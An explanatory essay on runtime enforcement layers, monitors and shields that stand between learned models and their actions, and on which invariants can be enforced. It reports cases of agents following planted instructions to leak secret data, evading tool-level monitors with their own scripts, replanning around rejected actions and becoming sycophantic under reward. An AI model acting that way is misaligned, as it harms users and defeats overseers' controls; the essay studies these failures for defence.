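# Runtime invariants between a learned model and its actions, and whether they can protect stated intent from optimisation

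## What is an invariant enforcement layer, and what is it supposed to protect?

An invariant enforcement layer is software that sits between a learned model and the world the model acts on. The model can only propose actions. The layer executes a proposed action only if the system's invariants, which are conditions that must hold at all times while it runs, would still hold afterwards. For example, a bank might let a language model draft payments while a separate program refuses any payment that would take the day's total over a limit. An engineer can check a short program that compares a total with a limit line by line, but nobody can tell from a model's internals what it will do in every situation.

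A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data (its parameters) rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training often includes adjusting the parameters to increase a reward, which is a score for each output. A computer can seldom measure what designers want, so the reward usually tracks a measurable substitute, called a proxy. For example, a company that wants its product to help people may count how often they come back. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, search or selection favours whatever scores higher on the proxy. The stated intent is what designers or users say, in ordinary language, the system is for.

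An effectful action, such as sending a message, moving money or putting content on a user's screen, changes something outside the model. The check has to happen before the action because nobody can take back a message once someone has read it.

For example, the makers of a phone assistant might say it exists for its users' well-being. Because well-being is hard to measure, they train the model on engagement, a score based on how often people open the app and how long they stay. The model can send notifications, choose what content comes next, and continue a conversation that might otherwise end. The makers also add an enforcement layer with three invariants: at most three notifications a day, none between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., and none after a user withdraws consent.

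The assistant is imaginary, but real companies also state an intent and track a separate measure alongside it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says its goal is to help users make good use of their attention, not to hold it. It also says it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Watching a return rate is very different from training a model on it, as the makers of the imaginary assistant do.

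### From proposal to execution

Suppose a user has not opened the app since noon. At 22:40 the model outputs a structured request to send this user a notification with a given text. The request is only data until the layer executes it. The layer first checks the time, the user's consent and the trace, which is the sequence of actions executed so far. Sending now would break the rule on quiet hours, so the layer either blocks the request or replaces it with a permitted one, such as the same notification at seven the next morning. If the model had made the request an hour earlier, with one notification already sent that day, the layer would have executed it unchanged.

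Ray (2026) formally defines this procedure in *What Can Be Enforced?*. His "gate" is a computable function *g*(*h*, *a*, *s*), where *h* is the history of effects already committed, *a* is the proposed action and *s* is a list of scores from judges. It returns one of three decisions: allow, which executes *a*; block, which replaces *a* with an action that has no external effect; or sub(*a*′), which executes a different action *a*′. The gate must decide before the action irreversibly commits.

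The scores are needed because some conditions depend on meaning. Ray gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. The first caps daily transfers to any one recipient, and the second bans sending anything after the user revokes access. Both can be checked by counting and keeping records. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list, and no exact program can tell in general whether a text contains personal information. A condition like this is called a semantic predicate, and the trained classifier or other language model that estimates whether it holds is called a judge. "This notification is manipulative" would also be a semantic predicate.

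Some designs delay the decision. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can hold an effect in a staging area, check it at the moment of commitment and release it later. The agent (the program in which a language model picks one action after another) keeps running in the meantime, so the monitor has to report a refusal or the agent would continue as if the effect had taken place.

### The reference monitor

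The basic design comes from computer security and is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be malicious. His panel recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. Anderson attached three requirements to it:

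- It must be tamper-proof, because a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, and found that it did not meet them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check for most of its own work on the user's behalf, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions,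 far too many to analyse completely.

Layers around language-model agents vary in how well they meet the same requirements. Many sit at the point where the agent calls a tool, which is a function such as "send email" that the surrounding software offers to the model. *Kairos* argues that a monitor placed there covers only the actions the agent declares. If the agent writes and runs a script that opens its own network connection, the monitor may not detect it. The *Kairos* monitor therefore sits at a lower level, where all input and output passes.

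On size and tampering, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, put their checks in a small core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about a program. They acknowledge that the proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, which has to be trusted, and that the barrier between the agent and the policy would not contain arbitrary Python code. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use much simpler checks, small Python functions that read the database and return allow or reject. These checks fail open, meaning that if one crashes, the call goes through. This prevents such crashes from blocking legitimate work, but the guarantee no longer holds when they occur.

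*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor, and adds that the facts supplied to the monitor must faithfully describe what has happened. For example, a monitor can't enforce a limit of three notifications if its counter misses half of them.

### Why the check sits outside the model

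It would be easier to write the rules into the prompt, the instructions that a language model receives before it starts work. Reddy and colleagues studied this approach in a simulated airline help desk, part of a benchmark called τ²-bench. The model was told to follow a document containing the airline's policy, but the booking software carried out any well-formed request, whether or not the policy permitted it. Compliance therefore depended on the model applying every relevant rule before every change. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. An operator would not know which of those cases to rerun.

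Without checks, a stronger model, gpt-5.2, completed 61.2% of runs, compared with 29.6% for the small one. When Reddy and colleagues switched on their four checks, at least one check still rejected a request in 43 of gpt-5.2's 250 runs. Some of those rejections were probably false alarms, since one of the four checks was right only 5% of the time in an audit on the smaller model.

Relying on the prompt is riskier when someone is attacking the agent. Palumbo and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1-mini agent a document with planted instructions to send top-secret material to an outside address. A prompt that forbade such leaks failed in all five trials. With a monitor outside the agent, there were no leaks in any of three configurations, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials on one small model are weak evidence of how often current models follow planted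 instructions. The monitor's result is better supported than the sample size suggests, because under one of the policies tested, the monitor traces which inputs may have influenced an email and blocks it if they include both untrusted and sensitive material, whether or not the model recognises the attack.

An O'Reilly article states the principle as "Prompts are not permissions" and compares the arrangement to an operating system, in which ordinary programs request changes and a privileged kernel validates them. In its example, a trading agent misreads a decimal separator and tries to buy 15,500 units of a cryptocurrency instead of 15.5, an order worth about 40 million dollars. A fixed limit of 50,000 dollars per order blocks the purchase regardless of the model's confidence.

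Training the rule into the model, like prompting, makes a forbidden proposal less likely but leaves the action available. In the well-being assistant, the engagement reward and any training about quiet hours also act on the same parameters, and they conflict wherever a late notification brings people back. If the rule is in a separate program, training does not change it.

### Two questions to keep apart

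An enforcement layer can have the right invariant and still fail to uphold it. For example, if two servers count notifications separately, a fourth can get out despite a limit of three. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* treats this as the question of trust, since a user who has established a policy may still wonder whether the people, hardware and software actually carry it out. Anderson's requirements address this question, as does Ray's notion of soundness, which requires the executed trace to obey the policy for every possible stream of proposals. Ray pairs soundness with transparency, which requires a compliant stream to pass through unaltered, because otherwise a layer that blocked everything would count as perfect.

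Even if the counter never fails, the invariants may not uphold the intent. The user could get three notifications a day, none at night, each worded to suggest that a friend may be upset with them. This would leave the user worse off than before without breaking any invariant.

Even on a small task, a policy can fail to capture what its writers intended. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues work through an agent that has to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. Their original policy allowed only public data, only to the address in a designated directory, and only one attempt. Sending Alice any unrelated public text would have satisfied it. They then required that the message body come from the function that strips out private fields. An attacker could still run other text through that function, and sending the result would use up the single permitted attempt. They prevented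 this by also requiring that the function's input come from the report. At each stage the monitor enforced the policy it was given, but, as they write, "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule."

Palumbo and colleagues draw the same boundary. They assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intends, so their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a security paper, but it means the proofs don't address the second half of the problem, which is whether the invariant matches the intent.

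### Where optimisation acts

The well-being assistant's proposals are not random. If they were, and the rules never changed, gaps in the rules would matter only occasionally.

Makers of language models typically take a model that has learned from large amounts of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then adjust it with reward signals. Changing those signals can shift the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company later explained, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

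Optimisation also happens during a single task, while the model's parameters stay fixed. In the airline experiments, an agent whose action is rejected receives a structured reason and may plan again. It can use that reason to find a compliant way to do what the user asked, as the designers hope, but the same search can also find a way around the rule. For example, if an assistant is refused a notification at 22:40, it might instead keep the user talking at 21:55 so that the conversation runs past ten without any notification.

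Operators tune the product over weeks. They run A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others the old one, and keep the version that does better on their metrics. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that positive A/B test results persuaded OpenAI to launch the sycophantic update, although some testers had found the model slightly "off". Operators can also tune the invariants. *DIR Governance*, documentation for the architecture in the O'Reilly article, recommends revising an agent's limits based on which proposals passed and which the layer blocked. A high rejection rate may mean that a limit is too tight. An operator who judges success by engagement sees every blocked notification as lost engagement, and can raise a limit of three a day to five without tampering with the layer.

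### What the guarantee covers

The strong claim for enforcement layers is that any action that passes the check is safe according to the policy, however the model arrived at it. In Palumbo and colleagues' conditional version, an action that the policy denies never executes, provided that every relevant action goes through the monitor and the facts the monitor receives are true. This holds for more capable models too, as long as they cannot break those conditions. Few other safety measures for learned systems offer this kind of guarantee.

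The doubt is about the words "according to the policy". *Kairos* observes that whether an effect is authorised often depends on intent that a monitor cannot specify in advance. Optimisation may widen the gap between the policy and that intent, because a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). The limit of three notifications stops the assistant from sending a fourth, but the assistant still ranks the remaining notifications by engagement.

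## Which invariants can a runtime layer enforce at all?

An enforcement layer must decide on each action using only the trace so far. This limits the rules it can enforce, however well engineers build it. The limit is the same whether a language model, a person or an ordinary program proposes the actions.

The well-being assistant may send at most three notifications a day. If *n* stands for a notification and *m* for midnight, the trace *n n n* obeys the rule, and so does *n n n m n*, because the count resets at midnight. The trace *n n n n* breaks it, and nothing later can repair this because the fourth notification has already gone out. A finite trace that no continuation can bring back into compliance is a bad prefix. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it begins with a bad prefix. In symbols, let *P* be the set of infinite traces that obey the rule. Then *P* is a safety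 property if, for every trace *x* outside *P*, there is a *k* such that the first *k* actions of *x*, followed by any continuation *y*, still form a trace outside *P*. The matching invariant is that the trace so far never contains a bad prefix.

"Nothing after opt-out" is a safety property too. Notifications are fine until the user opts out, and the first one after that completes a bad prefix. To enforce this, the layer only has to store whether the user has opted out.

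"Safety" is a technical term here, so a safety property can be a bad rule. "The assistant may send only insults" is a safety property, because the first polite message completes a bad prefix. A liveness property, by contrast, is a rule that any finite trace can still go on to satisfy. "The user eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because an answer might always come next.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

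Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps one at a time and stop the program when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors belong to this class. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The mechanism observes a single execution, so each execution must satisfy or break the policy by itself.
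- The program might halt at any moment. The mechanism therefore can't let a violation through in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- The mechanism must reject a forbidden execution after finitely many steps, because an objection that came only after an infinite run would never come.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor runs a machine with two states, "no file read" and "file read", alongside the program. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one. The opt-out rule has the same structure.

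In another example, a customer pays for a service. After the payment, a monitor can forbid the provider to do anything except deliver, but the provider can still do nothing. Guaranteed delivery is not a safety property, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it.

Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. Suppose no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. An overlong wait is a bad prefix, but the monitor can't prevent one by halting the program, because time passes even when the program is halted. If the limit counts the program's own steps, the monitor can stop the program before it reaches the limit.

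Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, generalised this point by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The assistant's layer can prevent a notification, but it can only observe midnight, an opt-out or a user's decision to keep scrolling. It could enforce a two-hour daily limit on app use only if it could close the app.

### Holding actions back

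A monitor with more options can enforce more. In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they worked out what such monitors can enforce on programs that may run for ever. Like Ray after them, they required soundness and transparency, but their definition of transparency requires only that a compliant execution keep its meaning, so the output can lag behind the input. An edit automaton can therefore hold back actions while the program continues as though they had taken effect, then release them all once the sequence has become acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction.

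For example, a policy might require any program that acts to perform an audit eventually. This policy has no bad prefix, because an audit could always come later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action until the program performs an audit. If the program never does, the output is empty, which the policy allows.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite execution satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. This condition is needed because the automaton can release the actions it has collected only when the whole sequence so far is acceptable. Renewal properties include every safety property and some rules that aren't safety properties, such as the audit rule.

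The method fails for the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program might open resources 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, and continue like this forever. It eventually closes each resource, but after its first step at least one is always open, so the automaton could never release the sequence.

The method also works only if the program can continue without the real effect. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it and then decide whether to send the email, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Actions whose effect depends on their timing cause a similar problem. A staging area like the one in *Kairos* gives a layer some of an edit automaton's power over effects that can wait, but most of the assistant's effects on its users can't be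 staged. For example, nobody can observe how someone reacts to a notification before sending it.

### When an action cannot be taken back

Ray considers a layer that must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't withdraw it afterwards. According to his main theorem, in a preprint from July 2026, such a layer can enforce a policy soundly and transparently exactly when the policy meets three conditions:

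- It permits at least one trace.
- It is a safety property.
- The layer's memory is sufficient to recognise the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite traces that do not contain a bad prefix.

The memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including one for each key, such as a payment recipient. If a rule depends on meaning, the theorem assumes that the layer receives the correct answer. Ray analyses the errors of real judges separately. Ray's transparency requirement, unlike that of the edit automata, applies at every step, so a layer violates it by holding back a payment until the confirmation arrives.

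One direction of the proof is by construction. Suppose a machine can read a trace action by action and recognise the good prefixes. The layer runs this machine on the executed trace. When the model proposes an action, the layer computes the machine's next state and executes the action unless that state is rejecting. A blocked action has no external effect, so the machine stays in its current state. The layer is sound because the executed trace never contains a bad prefix, and it is transparent because a compliant stream never leads to a rejecting state, so the layer never interferes with it.

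Conversely, no such layer can enforce any other kind of policy. For example, the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment has no bad prefix, because an agent that has paid can always confirm later. But an agent might propose a payment and then look up prices for ever.

The payment is also the first action of a permitted trace, in which the agent pays, confirms and moves on to other work, so transparency requires the layer to execute it. The layer has the same history and proposal when the agent will never confirm, so it must execute the payment then too. It must also execute each price check that follows, because a confirmation could still come after any number of them. It therefore allows an infinite trace with a payment and no confirmation, which is unsound. Blocking the payment instead would also have blocked an agent that was about to confirm.

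The general proof applies the same argument to any policy that isn't a safety property. Such a policy forbids some infinite trace even though every finite prefix of that trace could be continued in a way the policy allows.

The last step of this proof needs a correction. Ray defines soundness as the absence of bad prefixes and derives his contradiction from a bad prefix in the forbidden trace, but he chose a trace that has none. Under his definition, a layer that executed everything would count as sound for the payment policy. The argument works if soundness requires an infinite executed trace to satisfy the policy itself, as Ligatti and colleagues require of a monitor's output. Ray already uses soundness in this sense when he discusses payments and confirmations, so the theorem looks repairable.

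The proof also has to show that the layer's memory can recognise the good prefixes. The layer itself serves as the recognising machine, reading a finite trace one action at a time and rejecting it at the first action it doesn't allow. It allows every action of a good prefix because it is transparent, and it blocks the action that would complete a bad prefix because it is sound.

Extra powers do little to widen the range of policies a layer can enforce. Ray shows that being able to replace actions as well as block them doesn't let a layer enforce any more policies, although a good replacement may inconvenience the user less than a refusal. Random decisions don't help either, because on any compliant trace the layer must still allow each action with probability one. Even a layer that can run arbitrary programs can enforce only safety properties whose good prefixes some program can recognise.

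An engineer can still enforce a related rule, such as allowing nothing after a payment except its confirmation. The agent can still stop without confirming, as with Schneider's service provider. If the agent controls both steps, the engineer can also offer "pay and confirm" as a single tool, so that the agent can't do one without the other.

Ray's theorem treats blocking as harmless because the theorem counts only external effects. In some systems, doing nothing can break a rule. A drone that hovers until its battery is empty will fall. It needs a shield, a layer computed from a model of the environment that can block earlier actions leading to such a situation. The theorem also leaves out how an agent responds to a refusal, though Ray's reruns of agents under a working gate show that blocking can change what they propose next.

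### Can anyone tell whether a rule will ever fire?

A rule that blocks a notification when the day's count is both above three and below two can never block anything, and whoever wrote it would want a warning. Ray proves that no program can reliably tell, for every rule set, whether it can ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero.

The proof uses the known result that no general method can decide whether a given Minsky machine, a simple program with two such counters, will ever halt. Ray translates each machine into a rule set whose monitor carries out one instruction per action and rejects the trace if the machine halts. The rule set can block something exactly when the machine halts, so a method that could always tell whether a rule set can block anything would also decide whether the machine halts. The layer could still enforce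 these rules, because at runtime it only has to carry out the next instruction.

Rules like the assistant's are easier to check. In the restricted class that Ray analyses, counters never go down. Each test compares one counter, plus any amount in the current action, with a fixed number. An action that names one user or recipient reads and changes only that person's record, and separate groups of rules can't read each other's state. Whether such rules can ever fire is then decidable in PSPACE, meaning that a program can answer the question with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, though it may still take a very long time.

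Two simplifications make this possible. With a limit of three, the check needs to distinguish only the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than three", because a counter that never goes down can't return below the limit. The check also needs to cover only one user, because one user's record doesn't affect another's. If a mixture of actions takes someone over the limit, the actions that name that person would do so without the others. Ray also ran a program that compared the simplified rules with the originals on small cases, but he describes this as a regression check, not a machine-verified proof.

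This class includes spending caps for each recipient and the rule against sending anything after a user revokes access. It also includes daily limits, if the layer starts a new counter for each user and date and a trusted clock supplies the date. It doesn't include a rule that the assistant may never send more notifications than the number of times the user has opened the app, because that rule compares two counters. A layer could enforce it with one subtraction, but Ray's guarantee that a program can check the rule in advance doesn't apply.

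### Goals without a bad prefix

Suppose the makers of the assistant try to turn its purpose into the invariant "the user's well-being eventually improves", and suppose they can measure well-being every week. Even after a year of decline, well-being might improve the next week, so no finite trace violates the invariant. It is therefore a liveness property, which Ray's theorem excludes.

An edit automaton wouldn't help, because it would have to hold back every notification until the user felt better, and the notifications are supposed to make the user feel better.

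Adding a deadline gives the rule bad prefixes. "Well-being improves within thirty days" fails on any trace in which thirty days pass without an improvement. This is a safety property, but as with the limit on waiting time, there may be no action on the thirtieth day that the layer could block to prevent the violation.

The makers could instead write a rule that the assistant stops sending notifications after thirty days without a measured improvement. The layer can enforce this rule because only a notification can break it. The rule's value depends on how well improvement is measured, and the rule itself doesn't improve anyone's well-being.

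### Conditions on many traces at once

"Average well-being across users stays above a level" raises a different problem. Suppose the level is 5 on a ten-point scale, the assistant has two users, and the first user's trace leaves her at 4. The condition holds if the second user is at 7, which makes the average 5.5, but fails if he is at 5, which makes it 4.5. The first user's trace is the same in both cases, so nobody can classify it as compliant or non-compliant by itself.

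A hyperproperty is a condition on sets of traces. Formally, it is a set of permitted sets of traces, whereas an ordinary property is a set of permitted traces. A common example is a requirement on a service's mean response time over all runs. The first step of Schneider's argument shows that a monitor cannot enforce such conditions, because it observes only the current execution.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what counts as a trace. If one layer handles all the users, it can merge their events into a single record and compute the current average. A fall below 5 then becomes a bad prefix. But the layer can only observe well-being, so the average might fall even if the layer blocks every notification.

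Merging the records doesn't help when a condition compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Schneider's example is an information flow policy, which restricts what someone can infer about one value by observing another. Whether information flows from *x* to *y* in a given execution depends partly on the values *y* takes in other possible executions.

Suppose the makers promise that the assistant won't use signs of loneliness to choose its messages, and it then tells a lonely user that her friends are online. Whether this breaks the promise depends on what it would have sent if she had not been lonely, and the trace doesn't show that.

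Blocking removes possible executions, which never breaks a safety property. But Schneider notes that it can break a rule on information flow, because the remaining executions may be correlated in a way that the full set was not. For example, if the assistant sent messages at random and a layer blocked the cheerful ones only for lonely users, the messages that got through would reveal who was lonely.

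Schneider observes that, in practice, monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter safety property that rules out such flow. The monitor of Palumbo and colleagues does this when it blocks an email that both untrusted and sensitive inputs may have influenced, so it also blocks some emails that would have been the same without those inputs. The assistant's makers could likewise keep all data that might reveal a user's mood away from the model that chooses messages, but they would lose any helpful use of that data.

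The claim that an app is good for its users is also a comparison. It means they are better off with the app than they would have been without it, and only one of these two traces happens for each user. A company can estimate the average difference by giving the app to some people and not to others. That evidence might justify changing the rules later, but a layer deciding on one notification at 21:55 can't observe how this user's evening would have gone without the notification.

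### What this leaves for stated intent

Stated intent is often a goal to reach, such as better well-being, a resolved complaint or time well spent, whereas an enforceable invariant describes an event to exclude. Engineers can exclude many events that would work against the goal, and each exclusion may be valuable. For example, if the layer works, a person who has opted out of notifications stops receiving them.

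Schneider notes that several monitors working together enforce the conjunction of their policies, so adding more invariants doesn't change their type. If every rule only excludes things the assistant might do, an assistant that does nothing obeys all of them. Transparency stops the layer from blocking compliant proposals, but it can't make the model propose anything useful, and in the running example the model's makers trained it on engagement.

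## How can a layer avoid situations in which every remaining action breaks the invariant?

A layer that checks only whether the next action breaks an invariant can act too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 41 metres from the obstacle, another 0.1 seconds at 20 m/s causes no collision, so the layer allows it. The car is then 39 metres away and will hit the obstacle even under full braking. To prevent the collision, the layer has to brake at 41 metres.

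Ray's theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that blocking is harmless. The problem can arise in software as well as in cars. Suppose a user asks the well-being assistant for a medication reminder at 8 p.m., and the makers add an invariant that such reminders must go out on time. If the assistant has already sent three other notifications by 6 p.m., reaching the daily limit, then at 8 p.m. the layer must break either that limit or the new rule. To prevent this, it has to refuse the third notification, although that notification breaks neither rule.

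### Sets that the system never has to leave

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts inside the set stays inside it from then on. Whether a system stays inside depends on how something controls it, so engineers look for a set that the right actions can make forward invariant. For a system that moves in steps, a set *W* qualifies if it meets two conditions:

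- Every state in *W* satisfies the original invariant.
- In every state in *W*, at least one action leads to another state in *W*, whatever the environment does.

If the system starts in *W* and the layer permits only actions that lead back into *W*, the layer always has something to permit.

The states in which the car's distance from the obstacle is at least its stopping distance form such a set, because full braking shortens both by the same amount. The states in which the car hasn't hit the obstacle don't, because they include the state at 39 metres and 20 m/s, where the car can no longer stop in time. For the assistant, *W* contains the states in which it has sent at most two other notifications and still has to send the reminder, and those in which it has sent the reminder and at most three notifications in total. Staying in *W* is a stricter safety property than the original rules,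 and a layer can enforce it one action at a time.

### Computing a shield

For systems with finitely many states, a program can find *W* automatically. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, did this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They compute the shield in five steps:

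1. Engineers write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment", so G(level < 100) requires the level to stay below 100 litres. A program translates the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that enters an error state when a trace breaks a rule.
2. The engineers describe the environment in another automaton, the abstraction. It doesn't have to predict what will happen, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do. For the tank, it says that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out.
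3. The program combines the two automata into a safety game. In each round the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system replies with an action. The system wins if the play never reaches the error state.
4. The program computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can win however the environment plays. It can do this by starting with every state except the error state and removing each state in which the environment has a move that no reply can answer without leaving the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
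5. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that lead back into the winning region.

The set *W* is called the winning region. The tank's game has 602 states, and the finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in six litres, raising the level from 93 to 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres, because the tank could lose three litres during three seconds with the valve closed.

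Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation, whatever the agent did. The interference is minimal only relative to what the engineers know about the environment. If they knew only that the inflow was at most 10 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 69 litres.

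### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. The enforcement layers in the earlier sections mostly work the second way. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a correcting shield also works with an agent that has finished training, and that the agent needs no information about the shield. To reduce interference, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

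If the agent is still learning, the engineers must decide what it should learn from a correction. They can give the rejected action a negative reward, so that the agent learns to avoid it, or they can give it the reward its replacement earned. With the second scheme, the agent may come to propose unsafe actions as part of its best strategy, because the shield replaces each one with a safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield must stay on after training under either scheme, since even penalties don't guarantee that the final strategy contains no unsafe actions.

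They tested their shields in four settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent. In one of them it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield and no penalties, it learned faster and never crashed.
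- In the video game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could not surface without divers while it had plenty. The shield prevented every violation and left the score about the same.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best strategy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

Penalties for corrections didn't always help. In the larger grid world, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path. Computing the shields took two seconds or less for the grid worlds, the car and the tank, but these were small problems. In the grid worlds, the abstraction also described the environment exactly, which is the best case for a shield.

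### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A car's speed and position change continuously, so engineers can't list its states in a finite game without rounding them. Control theorists instead describe the safe set with a function *h* of the state, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth *h* whose gradient doesn't vanish at the edge, the set is forward invariant exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point on the edge.

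Nagumo's condition says nothing about how to behave before the system reaches the edge. Ames and colleagues therefore use a condition that applies throughout the set. The function *h* is a control barrier function if in every state some available control *u* achieves

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, *x* is the state, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. Nearer the edge it must fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets this condition keeps the system in the safe set. A safety filter passes a proposed control unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the closest control that does.

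In the braking example, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest possible braking. A suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *u*, which is negative when the car brakes. Therefore

ḣ = −*v* − *vu*/*a* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*).

Full braking (*u* = −*a*) gives ḣ = 0, so the car can meet the condition anywhere in the safe set. If α(*h*) is *h* per second, the condition becomes *u* ≤ *a*(*h*/*v* − 1). At 20 m/s and 100 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 60, and the filter permits any acceleration up to 10 m/s². At 60 metres, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 41 metres, it must brake at 4.75 m/s² or more.

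The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(*h*) = 10*h*, the car could hold 20 m/s until it was 42 metres away. The theorem assumes that the filter adjusts the control continuously, so a layer that acts only ten times a second needs some margin, as the opening example showed.

The obvious choice, *h* = *d*, fails because its rate of change is −*v* however the car brakes, so no control meets the condition close to the obstacle. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) addresses the same problem for cars following one another. When the function describing the desired safe set is not a control barrier function, the paper's designs use a different function with an "extended safe set".

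Ames and colleagues add that if noise or modelling errors push a system out of the safe set, a controller that meets their condition drives it back. This can't help the car, because outside the set *h* is negative and the condition requires it to rise, but full braking only stops it from falling.

### Accepting some risk

The kind of shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute forbids any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. With an unpredictable opponent, that may rule out almost every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead used estimates of how likely each action was to lead to a violation, and tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps.

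*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) extended this method to a two-player version of the game Snake. It uses a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For an action *t*, let *p*(*t*) be the probability of a violation within the next *k* steps if the agent takes *t* and then plays as safely as possible. Let *p*\* be the lowest *p*(*t*) among the available actions. The shield permits *t* if δ · *p*(*t*) ≤ *p*\*, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

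The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of permitted actions. But if the safest action carries a 40% risk, the shield also permits one with an 80% risk. The shield can't detect dangers beyond its horizon either, and Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may reach a situation where every action is risky. Their shield took less than a second to look up to 17 steps ahead, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon.

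Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 decisions has about a 63% chance of at least one violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that shields with a relative threshold therefore don't guarantee that the overall probability of a violation stays below a given bound.

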